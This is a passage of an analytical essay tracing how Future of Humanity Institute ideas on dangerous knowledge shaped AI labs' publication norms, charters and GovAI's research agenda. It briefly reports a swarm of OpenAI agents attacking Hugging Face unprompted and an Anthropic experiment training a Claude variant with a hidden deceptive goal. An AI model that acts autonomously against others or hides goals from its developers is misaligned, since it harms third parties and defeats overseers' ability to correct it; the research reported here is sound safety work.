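The Partnership was much more explicit about the influence of other professions. In a footnote to the white paper, it wrote that the way other high-stakes fields handle research had "heavily influenced" its thinking. It had published its own studies of the H5N1 dispute and of Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors. It proposed sorting AI research into levels of risk, like the biosafety levels used in laboratories, and asked the AI field to consider an equivalent of the American biosecurity board that had advised on H5N1. In its announcement, it also named biosecurity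 and cybersecurity as fields with established procedures. Campbell and her colleagues knew Bostrom's work well enough to cite it but credited these fields for the general approach, which is fairly strong evidence that the approach came from those fields.

### Trials and later use

Solaiman and colleagues wrote in November 2019 that several members were already trying out processes built on the project. Their examples were Salesforce's decision to publish its text generator, CTRL, and a contest to improve the detection of faked videos, which Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon ran with design advice from a Partnership steering committee.

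Salesforce's paper, *CTRL*, confirms the first example by naming the Partnership as the source of the outside experts who reviewed the release in advance. The instructions published with the model also include questions from early drafts of the Partnership's documents, with a request that users send in their answers. Salesforce nevertheless released every version it had trained, and the paper doesn't record what the experts advised. The Partnership clearly affected what accompanied the model, but there is no sign that it influenced the decision to publish.

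The contest is a weaker example because helping to design a competition is quite different from reviewing dangerous research before publication, and OpenAI's footnote gives no details of the process. The companies also had an interest in detecting faked videos on their own services.

Meta, formerly Facebook, used the white paper more directly a year after it appeared. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) described a family of language models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3. They cited the Partnership's recommendations for individual researchers, along with guidance from an American standards agency, as their reason for disclosing how they had trained the largest model. They released their code and a logbook of the training, during which hardware failures had forced at least 35 manual restarts. They also reported that the model produced toxic text more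 often than GPT-3, the kind of admission the Partnership wanted researchers to feel able to make.

Meta published the weights of models with up to 66 billion parameters and gave researchers the largest model's weights on request, under a non-commercial licence. Zhang and colleagues wanted people to study its limitations before anyone used it commercially. They also hoped to save others the energy needed to train a similar model, estimating that training theirs emitted 75 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, against 500 for GPT-3. This was less restrictive than OpenAI's interface, because approved researchers received the weights themselves. The citation isn't an independent endorsement, because Facebook belonged to the Partnership, but it does show that a large laboratory used the recommendations to argue for openness.

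### Impact statements at conferences

Impact statements came from computer science. In March 2018, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, proposed using peer review to reduce the harm computing does. Authors would have to discuss the bad effects of their work as well as the good ones. The Partnership on AI cited this proposal as the basis for its own recommendation on peer review, and it thanked Brent Hecht, a computer scientist who had helped write the proposal, for his comments.

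NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, introduced such a requirement in 2020. Every paper had to include a statement of its "broader impact", which did not count towards the page limit. The name caused confusion because America's National Science Foundation uses the same phrase for the benefits that grant applicants promise. Some authors wrote about how their research would help society. Others thought the conference wanted only risks, or discussed the ethics of their research methods.

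Researchers at GovAI published a guide to writing the statements, as did Hecht. Carina Prunkl and five colleagues, including Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe of GovAI, then wrote an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about making the requirement work. The Partnership cited the article in six footnotes, compared with one for Bostrom. It relied on the article's discussion of the benefits of reflecting on consequences, its examples of unclear ethical rules causing trouble for conferences, and its suggestion that authors needed sample statements. FHI's governance researchers therefore contributed considerably more to the white paper than the institute's founding ideas did. But the article appeared in 2021, so it can't have prompted NeurIPS to act the year before.

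NeurIPS changed the format in 2021 by introducing a checklist covering reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. The Partnership welcomed the extra structure. The checklist also replaced the ambiguous phrase with "negative societal impacts", which makes it harder for authors to answer with a list of benefits. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute had warned that impact statements could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research unless researchers thought about the effects before starting. The checklist may not address that concern, because authors can still leave it until just before the deadline.

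### Guidance on deployment

The white paper largely left commercial product launches to later work, although the Partnership recognised that AI companies often draw no clear line between publishing research and releasing a product. In October 2023 the Partnership issued separate guidance for companies that deploy foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products rely. The recommended precautions depend on how capable a model is and how its developer releases it. For the most advanced models, the Partnership favoured restricted access and gradual release before any decision to publish the weights. OpenAI had by then sold access to its models through an interface for more than three years, so the Partnership was recommending an existing commercial practice to developers generally.

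### Did the project spread FHI's thinking?

People with connections to FHI were involved throughout the project. At least three of the 20 people the Partnership on AI thanked for feedback had worked at FHI or GovAI: Anderljung, Toby Shevlane and Miles Brundage. The reading list on the project page includes the 2018 report on malicious use, Shevlane and Dafoe's paper on the offence–defence balance and GovAI's guide to impact statements. On this view, the Partnership brought work from Oxford to people at companies and conferences who would never otherwise have read it, and the missing terms hardly matter because several people had already relayed the arguments.

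On the other view, the Partnership's members already had the problem and would have sought advice anyway. The white paper cites several embarrassments unconnected to FHI. In 2016, Microsoft suspended its chatbot Tay within a day after users taught it abusive language. MIT withdrew a collection of images whose labels included slurs, and researchers were criticised for trying to predict people's sexual orientation or trustworthiness from their faces. Most of these cases concern discrimination, surveillance and damage to reputations. A company could want to avoid repeating them without having any view about the unilateralist's curse or the order in which technologies should arrive.

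The second view explains more of what the Partnership recommended. FHI's ideas came first and could have reached the project through several channels, but only the warning about roadmaps is distinctive of FHI. Biosecurity, computer security and the computer scientists' 2018 proposal could have supplied nearly everything else. FHI more plausibly affected the project's timing. The Partnership held its dinner in March 2019 because OpenAI had just withheld GPT-2, so if Brundage's years in Oxford helped bring about that decision, they also helped determine when the project began.

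## Differential development in company charters and strategy statements

The Partnership on AI's recommendations mostly concern how researchers publish work they have chosen to do. Differential technological development applies earlier, to the choice of what to build and in what order. A company that took the idea seriously would be more likely to show it in its general strategy than in its rules for publishing papers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published strategy statements. They want safety work to keep up with capabilities, but they also build some of the most capable models in the world.

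### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI issued its Charter in April 2018, ten months before it announced GPT-2. It published most of its research at the time, but it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. Bostrom had described much the same plan in his 2016 paper on openness.

OpenAI's founders had probably considered becoming less open before they could read Bostrom's paper. In March 2024, during a legal dispute with Elon Musk, the company published some of their early emails. In one from early January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, told Musk and the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. Until then he was happy to share everything, partly because it helped with recruitment. He was responding to an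 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about the danger of open research if AI improved very suddenly, a scenario that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had done much to popularise. Here again, FHI's warnings about advanced AI are a likelier influence than its theories of disclosure.

The 2018 report on malicious use, which three OpenAI employees co-wrote, came out two months before the Charter and is another possible source. OpenAI did not name the Charter's drafters or the "many people internal and external" it thanked for feedback. Michael Page, who had come from the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, already worked at OpenAI, so someone familiar with FHI's circle could have contributed.

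The Charter also makes the unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would typically do so once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Its stated reason was that a race late in development might leave no time for safety precautions.

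That reasoning closely resembles *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 FHI technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has some skill and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its system avoids disaster with probability s. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, so each chooses maximum safety. When e is high, a team may do better by choosing less safety, and adding more teams can increase the risk of disaster.

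OpenAI's promise would remove one team from the race. It would also reduce e, since OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. The promise matches an FHI publication more closely than anything OpenAI wrote about GPT-2 does, though people who worry about arms races could reach the same conclusion without FHI. The promise is also hard to enforce, because OpenAI would judge which rivals were value-aligned and work out the terms case by case.

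Another clause seems to conflict with differential development. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocating policy and safety would not be enough. Someone who wanted dangerous technology to arrive later would not obviously help to build it. But Bostrom argued that a comfortable lead leaves time for safety work, and a careful company could use that argument to justify getting ahead, even if trying to do so brought the technology closer.

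### Two extensions of the idea

In 2022 Sandbrink, Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Dafoe and Sandberg built on Bostrom's rule by examining in more detail how one technology changes the risk from another. They identified three kinds of risk-reducing technology.

| Kind | Effect on the risk | Familiar example | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Makes the risky technology itself less dangerous | Brakes on a car | Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons |
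| Defensive technology | Protects people from the harm | A vaccine | Software that finds and repairs flaws before attackers use them |
| Substitute technology | Provides similar benefits at lower risk | Wind power in place of coal | A specialised model in place of a general one |

The rule works only if someone can foresee these effects and change the order in which the technologies arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues thought that both were sometimes possible, and that the rule could still help after a harmful technology had begun to spread. They addressed governments and research funders as well as companies. Dafoe, one of the people who extended Bostrom's idea, had moved to DeepMind, a leading laboratory, the year before.

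The classification also shows why a company can't settle the matter by calling its work safety research. Good brakes make each journey safer but also let people drive faster. Similarly, a technique that makes a model more reliable may attract many more customers, and the revenue can pay for a more powerful model.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version of differential development for a different audience in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Some people in the technology industry were calling themselves "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, and wanted technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin suggested "d/acc", where the d could stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wanted to accelerate defences against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation, preferably ones that didn't need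 a powerful central authority to run them.

Buterin described d/acc as a rebranding of effective altruists' idea of differential technology development, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He credited the idea to the movement rather than to Bostrom personally. The change of emphasis is substantial, because Bostrom's 2002 paper favoured vigorous work on surveillance, which Buterin would regard as a threat under government control. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin also considered a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical time, so he kept Bostrom's proposal to slow dangerous technology, at least for emergencies.

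### Anthropic's "Core Views"

The wording of Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) reflects Bostrom's idea more clearly than that of the other two companies' strategies. The company wrote that one of its key goals was to "differentially accelerate" its safety work. It didn't credit Bostrom or FHI, but few people use "differentially" this way unless they have spent time among people who discuss differential development. Amodei, Clark and Askell had all attended the 2017 workshop in Oxford, though they could have picked up the expression elsewhere, since it was common among people concerned with AI safety.

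Anthropic divided its research into three areas. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at any sort of task. "Alignment capabilities" research develops methods for training a model to be more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" investigates whether those methods work, for example by examining a model's internal workings for signs of deception.

Anthropic generally didn't publish capabilities research, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This goes further than OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-2, which mainly concerned malicious use of one model. Anthropic was worried about the speed of the whole field, even if nobody misused a particular result. Bostrom would have called this a development hazard. Caution about misuse alone doesn't require a company to withhold a more efficient training method, so this policy is better evidence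 of the Future of Humanity Institute's influence than most.

A company interested only in revenue would also keep such methods from its rivals, but it would have had good reason to release Claude sooner than Anthropic did. Anthropic said it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

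Anthropic's policy still slowed only the spread of its methods, and the company kept developing more capable models. Its founders had already done a good deal to speed up the field. In the same statement, Anthropic said that members of its founding team had developed scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power and data, and had led the work on GPT-3. It added in a footnote that the team had wanted models that could read and write partly so that it could experiment with AI that engaged with human values. OpenAI published the work on scaling laws and GPT-3, and Leahy later blamed the GPT-3 paper for most of the damage.

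### Google DeepMind on openness and AGI

Google DeepMind has given commercial and safety reasons for publishing less. Hassabis told *Time* in January 2023 that the field might have to reconsider its openness, partly because some people read others' research without contributing any. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important generative AI papers to protect its competitive position. A fixed delay does little for differential development unless someone uses the time to prepare a defence.

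In the same month, Google DeepMind published its plan for advanced AI in a post, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, and a long technical paper. The plan identified four kinds of risk, and the paper concentrated on two: deliberate misuse, and misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The plan assumes that AI will progress without large sudden jumps, so that researchers can test safety methods on current models and expect them to work on slightly better ones. Safety and capabilities advance together under this plan, which has no general rule that protection must come first.

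Bostrom recommended this combination of less open capabilities research and published safety research in 2016. Google DeepMind also has the best-documented connection with his paper, because he thanked the company's three founders for comments, and one of them, Shane Legg, co-wrote the 2025 post. But an embargo designed to protect a competitive position can be explained without the Future of Humanity Institute's influence, and publishing safety research harms a company's position less than publishing its best training methods.

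### OpenAI's revised principles

In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out five principles for the company: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They omit the Charter's promise to assist a rival, as index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* pointed out. In *Our principles*, OpenAI instead says it expects that it will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. OpenAI left the Charter on its website, so it had not formally withdrawn the promise.

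The resilience principle is close to what Sandbrink and colleagues call defensive technology. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, Altman wanted countermeasures that would work against many pathogens, and rapid deployment of AI models to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. He proposed speeding up protection but did not agree to slow the technology that made it necessary. He also recalled the debate over GPT-2's weights, and thought the fears had proved exaggerated but had led to the company's strategy of iterative deployment.

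OpenAI had also shortened its mission statement. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that it removed the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit company. One missing word is weak evidence of how a company conducts research, but together with the missing promise, it suggests that OpenAI was less willing than in 2018 to make commitments that might require it to give up the lead.

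### Amodei's case for slowing down

Anthropic moved in the other direction in September 2026, at least in what it advocated. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", which is almost a definition of differential technological development. His reasons were that AI had recently begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

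Amodei had rejected a slowdown in 2023, when many people signed an open letter calling for a pause. He still thought he had been right, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers finally had useful work to do in that time. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists the work he had in mind: more reliable operations, alignment, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), and testing. A company following Bostrom's rule would have to be similarly specific about what it was waiting for.

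His plan had three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this step let others watch Anthropic without slowing it down, and that every measure that would slow it depended on somebody else.

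*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) answered some of this criticism in November. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to January 2027. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research intended to make later models more capable, though it could use the model for safety and security research during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* noted that the 14-day wait was much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wanted the law to require.

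Anthropic had also reassigned dozens of technical employees, mainly from teams working on training and running its models, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic was delaying capabilities while speeding up protection, and the exemption for safety research during the 14 days applied the same distinction to a single model. Of the company statements described here, this one comes closest to Bostrom's rule in practice.

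Outsiders could do little to check how much Anthropic had slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, and that Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety work during the delay. Embedded evaluators might be able to check both, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought laboratories had so far given them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic had at least mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

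### Does safety research need frontier models?

All of these strategies depend partly on the claim that people who want to make advanced AI safe have to work on advanced AI. Anthropic gave the fullest argument for this in 2023. It said that some dangers may appear only in systems with near-human abilities, and that some safety methods, such as having models debate each other or criticise their own answers, work only with large models. It also said that researchers need to see how methods change as models grow, and that if large models prove very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to provide convincing evidence.

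Anthropic argued that buying access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need to retrain the model and examine its internal workings. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described an example from July 2023. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, planned to train a version of Claude that appeared to be an ordinary assistant but had a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, to test whether standard safety training would remove the deception. The experiment required a capable model and the freedom to alter it. *The Checklist*, a plan for safety work at Anthropic, concluded that the company's safety research would suffer if the company lacked computing power or missed an important advance in capabilities.

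Anthropic acknowledged that research intended to improve safety could accelerate dangerous technology, and called the choice a difficult trade-off. The trade-off depends on whether the research speeds up protection more than it speeds up the danger. In a hypothetical case, a dangerous system is 48 months away and adequate protection is 60 months away, leaving a 12-month gap. If frontier research brings protection forward by 18 months and the dangerous system by 12, the gap shrinks to six months. If those two figures are reversed, it grows to 18 months. The company could truthfully report in either case that it had accelerated safety research.

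Critics focus on whether Anthropic speeds up AI development. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, found the company's "Core Views" unpersuasive because it didn't discuss the strong incentives for founders, funders and staff to accelerate, or how Anthropic would affect other laboratories. Even if Anthropic limited the pace of its own releases, it might still have prompted competitors to train bigger models.

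Amodei's main reply was that good practices also spread through competition, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He wrote that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. This may well work for practices that require little sacrifice, but it is harder to see why a rival would copy one that required it to fall behind.

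He also conceded that this strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In a footnote he added that the strategy still partly works for a company that is behind. The blogger thezvi took this as an argument against the strategy, since Anthropic could encourage safer practices from second place without speeding up everyone's progress towards superintelligence. Much of the disagreement concerns how strong the safety practices are. If careful engineering is enough to make advanced AI safe, spreading good practices may be worth some acceleration. If the problem is much harder, as thezvi believes, the acceleration does more harm than the practices do good.

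Anthropic could also argue that other companies would reach the same point without it. This argument was more convincing in 2022, when Anthropic kept Claude private, than in 2026, when *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described the company as winning the race and questioned whether the industry should set its own pace. The argument also fails Shevlane and Dafoe's test for publication, which was to choose a rule that the whole field could follow. The frontier moves faster if every laboratory goes there because the others are.

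Competition has changed Anthropic's commitments too. In its first scaling policy, in 2023, the company promised to pause if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan's reasoning is reasonable if one company's pause would achieve nothing, but it lets the least cautious competitor decide how fast the dangerous technology arrives.

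Anthropic's record of making sacrifices is mixed. In an exchange reported in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the company's efforts to accelerate, including deals for $500bn of computing and heavy spending on automating AI research. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices, such as delaying the model Mythos, filtering biological requests very strictly and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. thezvi accepted that these were substantial sacrifices, though he thought other considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Neither list establishes whether the company has advanced safety faster than danger.

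### How companies divide their effort

Spending figures could help settle the dispute, but the available ones don't separate safety from capabilities. Anthropic spent $8.95bn on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated from the prospectus that at least $5.93bn of this, or 66%, went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude, against $2.38bn on serving customers. The $5.93bn covers both training a larger Claude and running experiments like Hubinger's. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from the same prospectus that the core of the business plan was to have AI improve AI, which makes it unlikely that safety research takes up most of the total.

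Anthropic published a narrower measurement in September 2026, reporting that between 6% and 12% of its computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the kind of research, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Monitoring is only part of safety work, so the total share could be higher. Computing may also be a poor measure of safety work, because a researcher can make progress on interpretability with far less computing than a large training run needs.

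A bigger obstacle is that the same work can count as both safety and capabilities research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models less likely to produce harmful text, and also much more pleasant to use and easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that people who work on AI safety often argue about whether developing RLHF was safety research. The company believed it was, because later safety methods built on it. A critic could count the same work as capabilities research, so anyone dividing a budget between the two categories would have to decide which view to accept.

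In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year later. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised amount.

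## GovAI's research agenda before and after it left Oxford

GovAI's origins in FHI are easier to establish than FHI's influence on any company. In *Annual Report 2018* (Dafoe, 2018), GovAI's director, Allan Dafoe, called FHI its "institutional home". In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview with 80,000 Hours given while he was still drafting GovAI's research agenda, he said that FHI scholars, most notably Bostrom, had long been thinking about superintelligence, and that almost a dozen people had now formed a group to work on governance. GovAI is therefore the most likely place for Bostrom's ideas about dangerous knowledge to have lasted outside FHI.

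### The agenda of 2018

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) set out what researchers would need to know to help humanity through the arrival of advanced AI, mostly as questions with reading for each. Dafoe concentrated on extreme risks, partly because markets are less likely to deal with them. He named four: lasting totalitarian rule, war between great powers, superhuman AI that doesn't share human values, and competition that forces everyone to give up what they care about in order to keep up.

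Dafoe divided the field into three parts and compared them to aspects of planning a new city. The "technical landscape" covers what AI might be able to do, how soon, and how hard it will be to make safe, and corresponds to the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" corresponds to the quarrels between developers, residents and businesses, and "AI ideal governance" to the master plan they might agree on if they could cooperate. He admitted that the third part was the least developed.

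In the first part, Dafoe set out a range of views on how much safety costs, without choosing between them. On the easy view, preventing catastrophe adds perhaps 1–10% to the cost of developing a system. On a middle view it adds 10–100%, and the outcome depends on whether companies have enough incentive to pay. On the hardest view it costs more than the system itself, and the task is like landing on the moon without a test launch. How strict the rules need to be depends heavily on which view is right.

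### What Dafoe took from Bostrom

The agenda draws on *Superintelligence* throughout. Dafoe recommended four of its chapters as an overview of the field. He borrowed its term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world, and summarised its argument that a highly intelligent system could have any goal and would probably seek power to achieve it. He thanked Bostrom among the people whose comments had helped most, and took his list of principles for governing superintelligence from a paper he had written with Bostrom and Carrick Flynn.

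In a passage about closing off AI research, Dafoe also cited Bostrom's paper on openness and Krakovna's post on the same subject. He reasoned, much as Bostrom had, that if a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, it is arguably better for the leaders to stop their capabilities from spreading. But he was more concerned with who would withhold results than with which results a laboratory should withhold. He asked when a government might treat AI as a matter of national security, what legal powers it could use to control companies, and how the companies would respond.

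Dafoe cited the model of AI races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which came from his own institute, but treated its result as a hypothesis. He called it "a plausible and important proposition" that races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, and asked whether this holds generally. In a footnote he pointed to a 2004 model by the economist Johannes Hörner, in which rivals compete hardest when they are far apart.

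Dafoe named none of the three ideas about dangerous knowledge and technology, but he came closest to differential technological development. He asked how likely it is that AI that makes people wiser will arrive before AI capable of a decisive cyberattack. He was asking for a forecast, whereas Bostrom wanted to change the order in which technologies arrive. In the part on ideal governance, however, Dafoe asked which AI capabilities could help keep the world stable and what could make them more likely, which is the half of Bostrom's rule that concerns protective technologies.

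The absence of the unilateralist's curse is more surprising. Dafoe asked whether one leading developer, or several, could "stabilise" the world alone without risking catastrophe. He didn't ask how many others were in a position to try, although the curse depends on that number.

### What came from political science and economics

Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale and a research associate at FHI when he presented an earlier version of his three-part scheme at Stanford. The abstract of that talk, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, states that the work "must draw on the full body of social science and policy expertise". The agenda accordingly draws on international relations for the security dilemma, in which one country's defences alarm another, and for the question of whether a technology favours attackers or defenders, which Dafoe and Shevlane later applied to publishing. It also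 draws on economics for returns to scale, which could leave a few companies with most of the profits from AI, and for theories of why governments support national champions.

His general diagnosis, that the risks of AI are negative externalities, also comes from economics. Negative externalities are harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. The unilateralist's curse can arise without any such conflict of interest, so its remedy of having each company doubt its own estimate would not solve this problem.

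Dafoe therefore looked for institutions that change incentives. He sketched four kinds of international body, from weakest to strongest. The first would set safety standards that made clear what counted as compliance. The second would also check for violations and authorise sanctions, as the World Trade Organization does. The third could enforce the rules itself. The fourth would take control of the dangerous technology, as American officials proposed for nuclear materials in 1946. That proposal failed, and Dafoe listed it among the episodes worth studying.

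GovAI had already set aside FHI's theories of disclosure in its founding document, while it was still part of FHI, so leaving Oxford can't explain their absence.

### The same people, different work

GovAI kept many of its connections with the institute after 2021. Its executive director, Ben Garfinkel, and one of its board members, Jeffrey Ding, had published FHI reports that Dafoe cited in the agenda. Its chief of staff, Georg Arndt, had been a project manager at FHI. Toby Ord, a philosopher who had worked at the institute for many years, also sits on the board. Dafoe's agenda remained on GovAI's website.

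GovAI's other ties to FHI and Oxford weakened. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), Dafoe left the board in 2024, when GovAI separated from Effective Ventures, the charity that had been its legal and financial sponsor. In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to London. The 2024 and 2025 reports mention FHI only in Arndt's biography.

Much of GovAI's later work addresses the same question as FHI's ideas, whether a developer should release something dangerous, but uses tools from engineering and regulation. Many AI companies have adopted safety frameworks, which set thresholds of dangerous capability and state what the company will do to stay below them. GovAI's researchers designed a rubric for grading these frameworks. They also worked on safety cases, which were already common in other industries where accidents kill people. In a safety case, the developer has to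 argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In one template, the developer argues that a model is safe to deploy because it isn't good enough at hacking to increase the risk significantly.

Compute governance moves further from Bostrom's concerns. His *Information Hazards* is about controlling knowledge, and compute governance is an attempt to avoid having to do that by controlling hardware instead. Training an advanced model takes many specialised chips. GovAI describes computing power as easier to control than data or algorithms because outsiders can detect it, count it and deny people access to it, and because only a few companies make the chips.

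GovAI has also tried to measure risks that Bostrom only classified. In a 2025 report, Luca Righetti considered a scenario in which AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reached similar central estimates, though all of them were very uncertain. Such a figure could be more useful than the category "data hazard" to a company deciding whether to release a model, provided the company takes into account how much of the figure rests on judgement.

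Some of the newer research has little to do with catastrophe. GovAI reports that language models can directly help with an average of 17% of the tasks at American companies, or 47% if the companies build them into some of their other software. This work has a precedent in the 2018 agenda, where Dafoe devoted a section to inequality and lost jobs, but it doesn't obviously draw on Bostrom's ideas.

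### What happened to the vocabulary

Neither annual report contains any of FHI's three terms or mentions superintelligence. The table compares the wording of the agenda and the two reports.

| Idea | In the agenda of 2018 | In the reports for 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | Unnamed; questions about who might close AI research | Unnamed; capability thresholds and safety cases |
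| Unilateralist's curse | Unnamed; races and externalities | Unnamed; a study of companies that judge risk relative to competitors |
| Differential technological development | Unnamed; questions about which capabilities arrive first | Unnamed; "societal adaptation" and "AI resilience" |
| Superintelligence | Named often | Unnamed; "frontier AI" and "advanced AI" |
| Intelligence explosion | Named as one route to rapid progress | Unnamed; "AI R&D automation" |

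A renamed topic is evidence of influence only if it kept something distinctive from the original. The last row is the best example. Dafoe listed the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, with each generation helping to build the next, and he cited Bostrom among those who had argued that progress could be this rapid. GovAI planned to study the effects of automating AI research in 2026. This is the same question, but by then anyone following the industry would have asked it.

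Societal adaptation is a proposal for governments and companies to find ways of avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them and repairing the damage. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development calls for speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Societal adaptation keeps only the protective part, because it is meant for cases where slowing is no longer practical.

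The study of competitors comes closest to the unilateralist's curse. In it, GovAI's researchers identified problems with some companies' policies, which allow them to weaken their safeguards if a rival has already released a similar model without those safeguards. Bostrom and colleagues would have objected too, since a rival's release may only show that the rival was more optimistic. But the worry about races in Dafoe's agenda leads to the same objection and is more likely to be its source. GovAI also contributed to a paper on how outsiders should report flaws in AI systems, which drew openly on computer security.

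GovAI may also have changed its wording to suit its readers. Dafoe was writing for scholars and philanthropists who already cared about extreme risks, including many effective altruists. By 2025 GovAI was addressing ministers, regulators and companies, who are unlikely to welcome a briefing on superintelligence. Its staff could have kept Bostrom's beliefs while no longer using his terms. Their choice of subjects, such as epidemics and loss of control over AI, suggests that some of them did, but not that they had ever relied much on his theories of disclosure.

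### The paper on open models

GovAI's best-known contribution to the debate about releasing models appeared in the autumn of 2023, when some companies were publishing their models' weights and others were withholding them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examined whether developers should keep publishing weights as models improved. Its 22 authors included Garfinkel, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Aviv Ovadya, who had earlier contributed to the Partnership on AI's project on publication norms.

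They accepted that open-sourcing had been good for most software and most AI so far. It lets outsiders inspect a model, speeds up progress and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. But they argued that some models likely to appear soon could be so dangerous in the wrong hands that the risks of publishing them would outweigh these benefits.

Seger and colleagues separated the goals of open-sourcing from the practice itself and asked whether developers could reach those goals in safer ways. Developers could give researchers and auditors structured access, as Shevlane had proposed the year before. Trusted groups could collaborate under secure conditions. Developers and governments could spread control more widely by involving more people in building, testing and governing AI. Seger and colleagues conceded that all these methods have shortcomings and wanted to preserve open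 release wherever it was safe.

This reasoning involves comparing drawbacks with benefits and looking for a way to get the benefits with fewer drawbacks. It doesn't depend on any of FHI's three ideas. The unilateralist's curse would have supported a similar conclusion, but based on the number of companies able to publish such a model.

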